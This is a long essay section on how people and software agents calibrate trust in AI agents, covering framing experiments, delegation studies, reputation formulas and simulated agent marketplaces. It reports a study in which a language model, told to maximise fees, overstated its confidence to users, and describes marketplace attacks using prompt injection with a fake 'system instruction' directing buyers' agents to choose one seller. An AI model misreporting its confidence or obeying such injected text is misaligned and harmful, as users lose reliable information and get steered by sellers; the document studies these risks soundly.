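A company can also make a program seem more or less human just by describing it differently. *Talking body* mentions an early finding by Nass that people thought better of a computer labeled "teammate". Later experiments suggest that such labels have small and sometimes surprising effects.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, such as two personal assistants or two kinds of drone. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. When asked which they would trust for their own use, people chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%), which is consistent with no preference.

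When descriptions used verbs of agency, such as "collect", "monitor" and "choose", people chose the products described this way about 47% of the time for vehicles and drones, and 55% of the time for personal assistants and recommendation systems. But the assistants and recommendation systems had done about as well in an earlier round, when their descriptions used words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide". The kind of product therefore seems to matter more than the kind of human-like wording. Personal assistants are the closest to software agents, so an animate description may make people slightly more willing to trust an agent. The experiment can't show whether they would depend on it more, because nobody used the products, and people had to choose one even if they distrusted both.

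Chen and colleagues tested longer descriptions by assigning 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The companion video made people more likely to credit the models with mental abilities, but average trust in the models' outputs was lowest in that group, at 4.31 on a seven-point scale. It was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

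Nine months later, the researchers repeated the comparison with 604 people, who also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. In one, diving at a sunken city was first described as possible, then as completely banned. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with contradictory answers, so explaining how the program works may keep people more alert than a reassuring label does.

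*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports another case in which a more human-like description reduced reliance. This makes it hard to argue that animate language always leads people to trust software too much. However, none of these experiments compared the words "tool" and "agent" for a program that acts on its user's behalf. People could reasonably trust a companion less than a tool to get facts right, because a companion is someone to talk to.

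### Which description misleads

Critics of animate language want people to describe software as a tool or a machine. Ball (2026) points out in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that companies design most models to produce informal, first-person text that seems as human as possible. Inie and colleagues write "probabilistic automation" instead of "AI". They warn that human-like descriptions can lead people to overestimate a system's abilities on tasks it hasn't been shown to do, and can make it harder to see who is responsible when something goes wrong.

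Their own results give little support to the idea that such descriptions raise trust overall, but the warning about responsibility, which resembles Ryan's, doesn't depend on it. Calling the program a "tool" doesn't solve the problem, because "the booking tool failed" leaves out the company's staff just as "Helena booked the wrong week" does. Naming the company would solve it, whatever the program is called.

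Calling an autonomous program a tool also misleads people about what they need to check. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or modifies a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. The second question rarely comes up with a tool, because the user has already decided on the action.

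Suppose the employee thinks of her travel agent as a "booking tool". When it finishes, she checks the city and dates on the ticket, as she would check the total in a spreadsheet. She has no particular reason to look in her sent mail, where she would find that the agent had emailed the client to propose meeting on Wednesday, because the flights were cheaper. The ticket is correct for the new date, but she never authorised the change. If the word "tool" also made her trust the program more, as the tool video seems to have done, she might check even less. That is a guess, since Chen and colleagues tested trust in answers, not actions.

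"Tool" correctly suggests that people shouldn't assume the program cares about them, whether or not they think it has motives, and "agent" correctly suggests that it makes choices. But people read more than that into "agent", especially if the program has a human face. They may expect it to understand unstated wishes as a good secretary would, or to be loyal to them alone. Erickson's separation of a program's autonomy from its appearance suggests a way to avoid this. A company can be open about the program's discretion without presenting it as a person.

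For the Lisbon trip, the company could replace "Helena will take care of everything" with "This program chooses flights and hotels, can spend up to 400 euros, and can send email from your account without asking you first." Inie and colleagues might count "chooses" as human-like language, but it is accurate here. From this description, the employee would know to check her sent mail, or to withdraw the permission to send email before the agent starts.

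## Whether people trust agents to the right degree

Even if the company describes its travel agent accurately, the employee has to decide how far to depend on it. Her trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the agent is at the task she gives it. Overtrust means depending on an agent more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust means depending on it less.

Bonnie Muir wrote about calibrating trust in machines in the 1980s, and Lee and See later made it the aim of their advice to designers. Milewski and Lewis similarly proposed cues to help people judge an agent's competence. None of them wanted to raise trust for its own sake. In the Lisbon trip example, trusting the agent too much or too little wastes her time. A full check is worth her time only if the agent gets more than 10% of bookings wrong. If it gets 15% wrong but she believes the figure is 5%, she skips the check and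 loses 10 minutes per trip on average. If it gets only 2% wrong but she believes the figure is 15%, she checks every booking and loses 16 minutes.

Undertrust wastes more of her time than overtrust in this example, but overtrust can be far worse where mistakes are serious. If an undetected error loses her 2,000 minutes and the agent errs 15% of the time, she spends an average of 305 minutes per trip when she skips the check.

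She doesn't need a precise estimate, since believing 5% when the truth is 2% still leads her to the right decision. But one overall figure may not be enough, as with the refrigerator that was always right about bottles and always wrong about cartons. Lee and See used the term "specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system.

### What people say and what they do

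Studies of trust often confuse three things. Stated trust is how much a person says she trusts a system. Willingness to delegate is which tasks she says she would hand over to it. Observed reliance is which tasks she actually hands over, or which of its results she accepts without checking. A writer might think an agent is very accurate and still refuse to let it write her speech, because she wants the words to be her own.

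People also rely on machines they don't much trust. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. People tended to use the controllers when their trust in them was greater than their confidence in their own ability. By this rule, someone with little trust in a machine will still delegate to it if she has even less confidence in herself.

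Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to complete an assignment from the company's hiring process with the same programming agent, thinking aloud as they worked. The participant with the lowest trust score, a designer who knew little about data science, left the work to the agent anyway. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to."

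Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left. When the researchers gave the agent the whole assignment at once, it used some of the data to make up who had left, then used the same data to predict it. For instance, it might count people with few meetings as leavers and then use the number of meetings to predict who leaves. The resulting model looks more than 90% accurate but has learned nothing about why people leave. Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants noticed, although four were experts.

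People who began with more trust in AI were more confident in what they produced (ρ = 0.68, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly) and more satisfied with using AI, but their work was no more complete or valid. The trust score averages two questions about trust with two about comfort in delegating, so it can't separate stated trust from willingness to delegate.

Ma and colleagues compared what people said about delegating with what they did. Participants rated how involved they usually stay when they work with AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the same scale to rate them from recordings. On average, the 12 less expert participants rated themselves 1.08 points higher than the researchers did. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it. The eight experts had an average gap close to zero because the three who overstated their involvement offset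 the five who understated it.

One senior designer, for example, said he led the work himself, but he sent the agent only two messages in the session, one to paste in the assignment and one to ask whether the result met the requirements. He handed in complete work but couldn't explain afterwards how his model worked. Across the group, people who stayed more involved finished less (ρ = −0.59) but understood more of what they had made (ρ = 0.73).

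Part of the gap between what people said and what they did may arise because the question asked about their usual work, while the assignment was unfamiliar to most of them. One data scientist said he normally reads only the agent's summaries but starts by hand when a dataset is new to him. The study was also small, and Ma and colleagues present its results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

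The results of consumer surveys also depend on wording. Researchers could ask whether people would use an AI agent "to help with shopping", or whether they would let one spend 400 euros from their account without asking first. More people will probably say yes to the first question, because it also covers a program that only compares prices. A company that sells agents might therefore prefer the first question, while a company that sells fraud protection might prefer the second. Neither question measures how many people would check the purchase afterwards.

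### How people learn from an agent's results

People might learn to trust an agent to the right degree just by using it and seeing how well it does. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 American adults. Each did three tasks with what appeared to be one AI system: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

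They compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Applying it required knowing how firmly each person held her first estimate, so they asked beforehand how a single right or wrong answer would change it. Suppose a woman starts at 70% and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. After one wrong answer, her estimate should fall to seven out of eleven, or about 64%. On average, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the rule required, which would leave hers at about 67%.

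Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Somebody who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one about 3 points higher, even though the script made the AI's accuracy on grammar unrelated to its accuracy on pictures. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, since participants had no way to know that the tasks were independent. They knew that they were dealing with the same system, and a company that makes a poor grammar checker may well make a poor trip planner too.

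The carry-over could still mislead the employee. If her agent writes excellent emails, she may expect it to be good at scheduling too, although the two skills have little in common.

Whether participants delegated depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. Among participants with the same belief, those more confident in their own ability delegated less. This fits Lee and Moray's rule fairly well.

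The slow learning seems to conflict with the experience of DowQuest's users, who gave up after one bad list of results, and with other experiments in which a few visible errors sharply reduced people's reliance on an algorithm. The difference may be that Biswas's participants had to stay for all ten rounds and saw the AI's answer in each, even when they hadn't used it. Someone who stops using a product sees no more of its results, so she doesn't learn from them if she has judged it too harshly. Overtrust is easier to discover because the person keeps using the agent and eventually sees its mistakes.

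The experiment also made learning easier than it usually is. Participants saw the correct answer within seconds, while the employee may never find out that a better flight was available.

### When the agent reports its own confidence

An agent can also tell its user how likely it is to succeed, which helps her decide what to check if the agent reports honestly. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when the agent earns a fee for every task it gets, whether or not it succeeds.

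Their game has two rounds, with a new task in each. In the version they tested, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends 0.50 in effort, which leaves her with 0.50. If she delegates it, she pays a fee of 0.10 and the agent may fail. Delegating is therefore better for her only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. Each round has five steps:

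1. The agent learns whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The user can't tell which it is.
2. The agent reports either "85%" or "15%".
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If not, she learns nothing more about it.
5. She revises her beliefs about how honest and how able the agent is, and takes them into the next round.

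Able agents find 80% of their tasks easy, and less able ones find 20% easy. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has.

If she expects every agent to be honest, she takes a report of 85% to mean that the task is easy. Even easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she puts any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report 85%, collect the fee and probably fail, without losing her trust. Once strategic agents do this, she is wrong to expect honesty. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing what it does. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium in this game.

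A more suspicious user can allow for this, up to a point. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and, independently, a 50% chance that it is able, and she knows that strategic agents always report 85%. Half of all tasks are easy, and another quarter are hard tasks given to a strategic agent. The agent reports 85% in both cases, so only two-thirds of those reports come from easy tasks, and the average chance of success behind them is about 62%, just enough for her to delegate. If the agent then fails, she lowers her estimate of the chance that it is honest from 50% to about 13% and does the second task herself.

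If a strategic agent with a hard task reports 15%, it gives up the first fee but keeps the user's trust for the second. If it reports 85%, it earns the first fee but has an 85% chance of losing the second. The agent always overstates if it values the first fee at more than 85% of the second, and overstates only some of the time if it values the first fee less than that. In this game, users who start out with much more trust get the least honest reports, because they will forgive one failure and the agent therefore does best by overstating every time, however much it values the later fee.

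The researchers also gave the agent's role to a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and calculated the user's decisions instead of using a person. They told the model whether each task was easy or hard, and it reported high confidence on 56% of the hard ones. In the cases where the theory predicted that it would always report high confidence on hard tasks, it did so 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate. They also told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its fees, so the result doesn't show that models mislead users without being told to seek fees. The study covered only one model.

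In a further test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82%, and it got 73% of the answers right. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. They also made the model's reports less useful for choosing which answers to check, because its confidence was only 14 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, down from 29 outside the game.

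Using the reports from the version with easy and hard tasks, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed them would lose 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent reports, 71% of that loss would remain. She could know how often a report of 85% is true and still be unable to pick out the hard tasks, because the agent gives many of them the same number as the easy ones. To tell them apart, she needs evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as a quick look at the work itself.

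### What people delegate in practice

Companies that run agents can see what people hand over to them. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*. Some of the researchers work at Perplexity. According to *AI Agent Adoption Study*, an online summary of the paper, productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent. Over time, users moved from media and travel towards more intellectually demanding subjects.

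This could be sensible caution, with people trying the agent on a film or a holiday before giving it more serious work. People could also be carrying trust over from one task to another, as Biswas and colleagues found, even though an agent that picks good films may be bad at research. Usage figures can't distinguish the two because they measure how much people relied on the agent, not whether it was reliable enough to justify that.

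Comet's users had little published evidence for judging how much to trust it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the technical and safety features of agents already in use, found no benchmark results or independent tests for Comet. The index also reports that Comet runs on its own once the user starts it, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive steps.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex agent, describes software development as a field where AI's output is comparatively easy to verify. If any users learn from experience how much to trust an agent, programmers should be among them.

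Some of the best data on experience concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Under its original settings, it asked the user to approve each action, but she could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

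Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would be a good sign that their trust is well calibrated. But some interruptions aren't supervision. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

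The company also believes that people give its agent less freedom than it could handle. It points to METR's estimate that one of its models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) lasted about 42 minutes. It accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures a person's working time and the other the agent's. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes only half the time. Most people shouldn't leave an agent that fails that often alone for long, so the comparison is weak evidence that people trust the agent too little.

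Someone who approves every step isn't necessarily being careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so even attentive users would have a high approval rate. A test with 1,053 paid professionals is more worrying. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

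The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. But the artificial test conditions alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout. Someone who approves every request without reading it relies on the agent almost completely, even if their settings look cautious.

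### Why an autopilot is easier to judge

Much of the early research on calibrated trust dealt with machines that did one job, such as controlling a pump or flying a plane. An autopilot that holds a plane at a set height does much the same thing on every flight. Pilots train for the situations in which it is known to fail, and the software rarely changes. A pilot's experience of past flights is therefore good evidence of how the autopilot will perform on the next one. A general-purpose agent may book a flight one day and summarise a contract the next, and the model it runs on may change, so a user's past experience is weaker evidence of how it will perform.

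Suppose the employee's agent has booked 20 trips without a mistake. That is fewer than the 29 faultless trips she would need to be fairly confident that its error rate is below 10%. By the same calculation, 20 successes rule out only error rates above about 14% at the 95% confidence level (0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05). The true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about one booking in seven, and one in seven is too high for her to skip the check.

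This calculation assumes that each of the 20 trips was equally likely to go wrong. If 15 were simple return flights and only five also involved a train, she has just five successes by which to judge how the agent handles trips with trains. Five successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Agents tend to fail more on some kinds of task than on others, so an agent might do well for months and then fail on its first trip with an overnight connection.

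A new model can make even this evidence out of date. If the company replaces the model after her twentieth trip, she can reasonably expect the new one to be similar, but she hasn't yet seen it succeed. The replacement could be better overall but worse at the trips she takes most often.

She would learn faster if she recorded results separately for each kind of trip and checked a few bookings more closely after each change of model. But she takes too few trips to learn much about the unusual ones. A company that handles thousands of bookings a week could measure its agent's error rate on rail connections within days of introducing a new model, and could publish that rate before she has to book a rail connection.

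## How agents decide whether to trust other agents

The employee's agent sometimes has to decide how much to rely on other agents. Suppose several hotels in Lisbon have their own agents, which answer questions and quote prices. One offers a quiet room near the client's office for 110 euros and requires immediate payment. The employee's agent has never dealt with that hotel's agent. If it asks her about every unfamiliar agent, she has to do much of the work herself, so it needs its own way to judge them.

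An agent could benefit from dealing with other agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, point out that a business may not list everything it offers on its website, so customers have to phone to find out the rest. Two agents can exchange these questions and answers with little effort. But a hotel's agent can also falsely describe a room facing a tram line as quiet.

The law gives the employee little protection against that. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) observe in *The Beta Reputation System* that legal action over an online purchase often costs more than the purchase was worth, and that the applicable jurisdiction is often unclear, so it is better for her agent to avoid bad sellers in the first place.

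### Marsh's threshold for cooperating

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, was one of the first attempts to turn trust into something a program can calculate. At the time, researchers who built groups of cooperating programs generally assumed that all the programs were trustworthy. Marsh thought this assumption could not be justified outside a laboratory.

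Marsh distinguished three kinds of trust: an agent's general readiness to trust anyone, its trust in a particular agent, and its trust in that agent in a particular situation. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, for example, but not to fly the plane. Each kind of trust is a number from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because he thought that trusting involves considering the evidence, which someone who trusts blindly no longer does. Nguyen holds almost the opposite view, that trust is an attitude of not questioning.

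To decide whether to cooperate, the agent calculates two numbers:

- situational trust = *U* × *I* × *T*
- cooperation threshold = *R* ÷ (*C* + *T*) × *I*

*U* is how much the agent expects to gain from the deal, *I* is how important the deal is, and *T* is how much it trusts the other agent, based on similar past dealings. *R* is the risk it perceives, and *C* is how competent it thinks the other agent is. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. *And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter on the model, reduces this to comparing how much trust an agent has with how much it needs.

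Marsh also let agents differ in temperament. An optimist takes *T* from its best past experience of the other agent, a pessimist from its worst, and a realist from the average. Suppose the employee's agent has dealt with a hotel's agent three times, and its trust on those occasions was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If *U* is 0.8, *I* is 0.5, *R* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.9, its temperament decides what it does:

| Temperament | *T* | Situational trust | Threshold | Decision |
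|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.11 | Cooperate |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.13 | Cooperate |
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | Refuse |

Oddly, the formulas also make the agent treat a vital meeting and a trivial one alike, because importance, *I*, is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out whenever it is above zero. Marsh considered another version, for urgent jobs that somebody has to do, in which the threshold falls as importance rises, so importance does affect the decision.

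The threshold causes worse problems when the agent distrusts the other agent. Suppose it strongly distrusts a hotel's agent (*T* = −0.8) and thinks it rather incompetent (*C* = 0.3), while *U* is 0.8 and *I* and *R* are both 0.5. Its situational trust is −0.32. But *C* + *T* is now negative, which makes the threshold −0.5. Situational trust is above the threshold, so the agent should cooperate. Marsh found results of this kind in his own tables, called them nonsensical, and suggested taking *T* out of the threshold again. The threshold in this example would then be 0.83, and the agent would refuse.

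Marsh wrote in his summary that "we would prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise", and the formulas are precise enough for anyone to find such mistakes using basic arithmetic. Choosing the numbers to put into them is harder. Marsh admitted that he had no clear way to estimate risk, and an agent that meets a stranger has no past dealings from which to calculate *T*.

### The beliefs behind the number

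Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, asked what an agent has to believe before it delegates. In their 1998 paper *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), they described trust as a bet. They began with people's reliance on objects and tools and worked up to trust based on morality and reputation.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, list the beliefs in detail. The agent that delegates must believe that the other is competent, intends to do the job and won't change its mind halfway. It must also believe that it is better off depending on the other agent than doing without it. Its degree of trust is the product of three numbers, each of which measures how certain it is of one belief:

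degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity covers everything outside the other agent's control, such as whether any rooms are left to sell. Willingness is itself calculated by multiplying the agent's certainty that the other intends to do the job by its certainty that the other will persist.

Castelfranchi and Falcone were responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that talk of trust in business adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they think the probability comes from a person's beliefs about the other party, and that those beliefs matter in their own right. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy he doesn't know. His son goes to the same school as the boy, so the father asks him about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability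 of an assault.

The employee's agent might face a similar choice between two hotels. The Alfama hotel's agent is honest and able, but a conference has filled the city and the hotel may have no room to sell, so opportunity is 0.6 and the other two numbers are 0.95. The Baixa hotel has plenty of rooms, but its agent may switch the employee to a worse one after she has paid, so willingness is 0.6 and the other two are 0.95. The degree of trust is 0.54 in both cases, but the employee's agent should respond differently to each. It can insist on paying the Baixa hotel only on arrival, which gives that hotel a reason to keep its word. For the Alfama hotel, a backup booking elsewhere would help more, because paying on arrival would not free a room.

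This is a good argument against keeping only the final number. It is less convincing against using probability at all, because the agent could estimate its chance of getting a good room under each possible arrangement and reach the same decisions. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves multiply degrees of certainty.

The multiplication also assumes that the beliefs are independent, which doesn't fit their point that an agent with strong abilities can create opportunities for itself. If the Alfama hotel's agent is good enough to find the employee a room at a sister hotel, its chance of success is higher than 0.54.

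They add that a single probability isn't enough, because an agent may refuse a deal whose worst outcome is unacceptable, however unlikely that outcome is and however much the agent could gain. For example, the employee might never want her agent to pay a stranger more than 200 euros in advance. They also warn that an agent should stop asking for evidence when the next piece of information is worth less than the effort of getting it.

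### A score from past conduct

The most obvious source for an agent's beliefs about a stranger's willingness is other agents that have dealt with that stranger. Reputation, in this sense, is an estimate of an agent's future conduct computed from reports of its past conduct.

Jøsang and Ismail, who worked at research centres in Brisbane, based their estimate on standard statistics. If an agent has behaved well *r* times and badly *s* times, the expected probability that it will behave well next time is:

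(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Before any reports arrive, the formula assumes that every rate of good conduct from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each report makes some rates more likely and others less so. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. This is equivalent to starting every agent with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one.

A hotel's agent with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. An agent with one good report and nine bad ones scores 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17, and a newcomer with no reports scores 0.5.

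The imaginary reports keep an agent with a short record from scoring too high. Taddeo's model, which divides successes by attempts, gives an agent with one success in one attempt a perfect score, while this model gives it 0.67. An agent with 80 good reports and 20 bad ones gets 0.79, only slightly more than one with eight good and two bad. But its curve is much narrower, so the estimate is much more reliable, which an agent that looks only at the score would miss.

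Jøsang and Ismail added optional refinements. A half-satisfied customer's report can count as half good and half bad. Reports on expensive purchases can count for more than reports on cheap ones. Reports can also count for less as they age, which matters if an agent changes its behaviour.

They tested fading, which gives older reports less weight, on an agent that behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without fading, the agent ends with a score of 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. If each report loses a tenth of its remaining weight whenever a new one arrives, the score falls to 0.14. This would help when a hotel replaces the model behind its agent with a worse one but keeps the agent's name. But fading also helps bad agents recover. After 25 bad reports followed by ten good ones, an agent scores 0.64 with fading and only 0.30 without it.

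### New names, fake customers and friendly ratings

The same formula gives an agent with a low score a reason to register under a new name. The hotel's agent, which scores 0.17, would need eight good reports in a row to get back to 0.5, but it would get 0.5 immediately under a new name.

The people who run a reputation system can give newcomers a lower starting score. Suppose they give every agent one imaginary good report and five imaginary bad ones. A newcomer then scores 0.17, and the bad agent, which now scores 0.13 under its old name, gains very little by changing it. But an honest newcomer now needs 14 good reports to reach 0.75, instead of two under the original formula. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued more generally in 2001 that distrust of newcomers is one drawback of letting people change names freely. An entry fee or a rule limiting each company to one name has a similar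 effect.

An agent's owner can also invent customers. If he creates 20 accounts and each reports one good booking, the score rises from 0.17 to 0.69. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that such attacks are practically always possible unless a trusted authority certifies identities. Software agents make the problem worse, because one person can run thousands of them and they can write convincing reviews.

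Jøsang and Ismail address this by weighting each report by the reputation of whoever made it. A good report counts as about 0.63 of a report if it comes from an agent with five good reports and no bad ones, and about 0.29 if the agent has three good and three bad. A report from a brand-new account counts for nothing, so the 20 fake customers would leave the score at 0.17.

In a new marketplace, however, every account is new, so no report would count unless the operator chose some accounts to trust at the start. The method also treats good sellers as reliable witnesses, although an agent can be scrupulous about its own bookings and still lie about a competitor's.

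People with real accounts can also cheat by agreeing to praise each other. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built partly by rating each other favourably and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Even if eBay had used weighted reports, the honest sales would have given the men's praise for each other some weight. Counting expensive sales for more would have made the fraud more expensive to prepare, at least if the earlier sales were small. It wouldn't have stopped somebody patient enough to build up a good record and then use it for one large theft.

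Ratings can also be dishonest even when raters aren't colluding. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a finding that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated. They take this to mean that people returned favours and punished complaints. A buyer who expects revenge may well keep quiet about a bad seller, and the formula can't correct for reports that were never made. A marketplace can reduce the fear of revenge by keeping both ratings hidden until each side has submitted one. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

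Jøsang and Ismail said that they had not tried to solve the problem of agents changing identities. They assumed that a central service authenticates every agent and that no agent can switch names. This assumption is important, and a system without a central service needs another way to authenticate agents and prevent them from switching names.

### When language models do the judging

An agent that runs on a language model can read a seller's description, ask questions and choose an offer much as a person would, without needing a formula. Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market with invented customers and businesses to test how well this works. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. The buying agents could search for sellers, exchange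 messages with them, receive offers and pay.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating or live music. A purchase that met all of these requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and one that missed even one was worth nothing. For example, if a meal costs $11 on average, a customer who pays that price ends up $11 better off if the meal meets all her requirements, and $11 worse off if the restaurant lacks the live music she wanted.

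GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the buyers' agents received only the three best-matching businesses, but they did less well when they had to run their own searches. The leading commercial models still beat an imaginary buyer who always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and knew nothing about its other features, so the agents learned useful things by asking.

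Giving the agents more choice made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few of the sellers they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

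Part of the explanation may be that all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. With a long list of sellers, more of the early offers come from businesses that don't suit the customer. Even if every seller is honest, the employee's agent could take the 110-euro room simply because that hotel's agent answered first. Instructing the agent to collect several offers before comparing any of them might help a good deal.

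Bansal and colleagues also had some sellers cheat. One restaurant claimed a place in the Michelin Guide and a James Beard Award nomination, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The cruder attacks used prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model in text it is supposed to treat as information. One restaurant's description appeared to end and then gave a false "system instruction" that customers' agents must always choose it. A stronger version announced an emergency and claimed that a named rival had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

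Prompt injection has no counterpart in the older models of trust. An agent that uses Jøsang and Ismail's formula takes two numbers, and a seller can change them only by getting somebody to file a report. A language model receives both the seller's description and its own user's instructions as text, and it may confuse the two. The false awards are a more ordinary problem. However well the model reads, it can't tell from the description alone whether the restaurant is in the Michelin Guide, so it would have to check the guide. A seller's agent can also mislead without such tricks, as the model in Arghal and colleagues' game did when it overstated its confidence to earn fees.

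These results come from simulations, and the models in the marketplace date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to fool. The market was also unusual in having no ratings. Sellers wrote their own descriptions, so a buyer's agent had little to go on except what sellers told it. The researchers designed the software so that others could add ratings, but this experiment doesn't show how much a good reputation system would have helped.

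### What agents can show one another

Bansal and colleagues list five protocols, or sets of common rules, that let agents from different makers work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools. Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol let agents talk to one another directly, as does the Agent Network Protocol, with an emphasis on decentralisation and security. Google's payment protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, covers purchases. Agents that use such protocols can offer each other four main kinds of evidence.

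An *identity credential* shows who is behind an agent. The hotel's agent signs its messages with a secret key, and an organisation that has checked the hotel's papers certifies that the key belongs to the hotel. The employee's agent can then be sure that it is dealing with that hotel and will recognise it next time. This makes it harder for a hotel to come back under a new name, particularly if the certifying organisation refuses to issue a second credential. The credential doesn't show that the hotel is honest, since a cheat can have genuine papers. Because the credential usually belongs to the company, the company can replace the model behind its agent without changing it.

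A *verifiable proof* shows that a particular thing is true or has happened. Google's payment protocol uses digitally signed "mandates", which record what a user has authorised. These mainly help the hotel, which doesn't know the employee's agent either. If the employee has signed a mandate for one room at up to 120 euros, the hotel can check that her agent has permission to spend the money. Other proofs can show that a certain program produced a certain result. But even a flawless proof that the hotel's agent runs a well-known model doesn't show what the model will do when its instructions favour the hotel.

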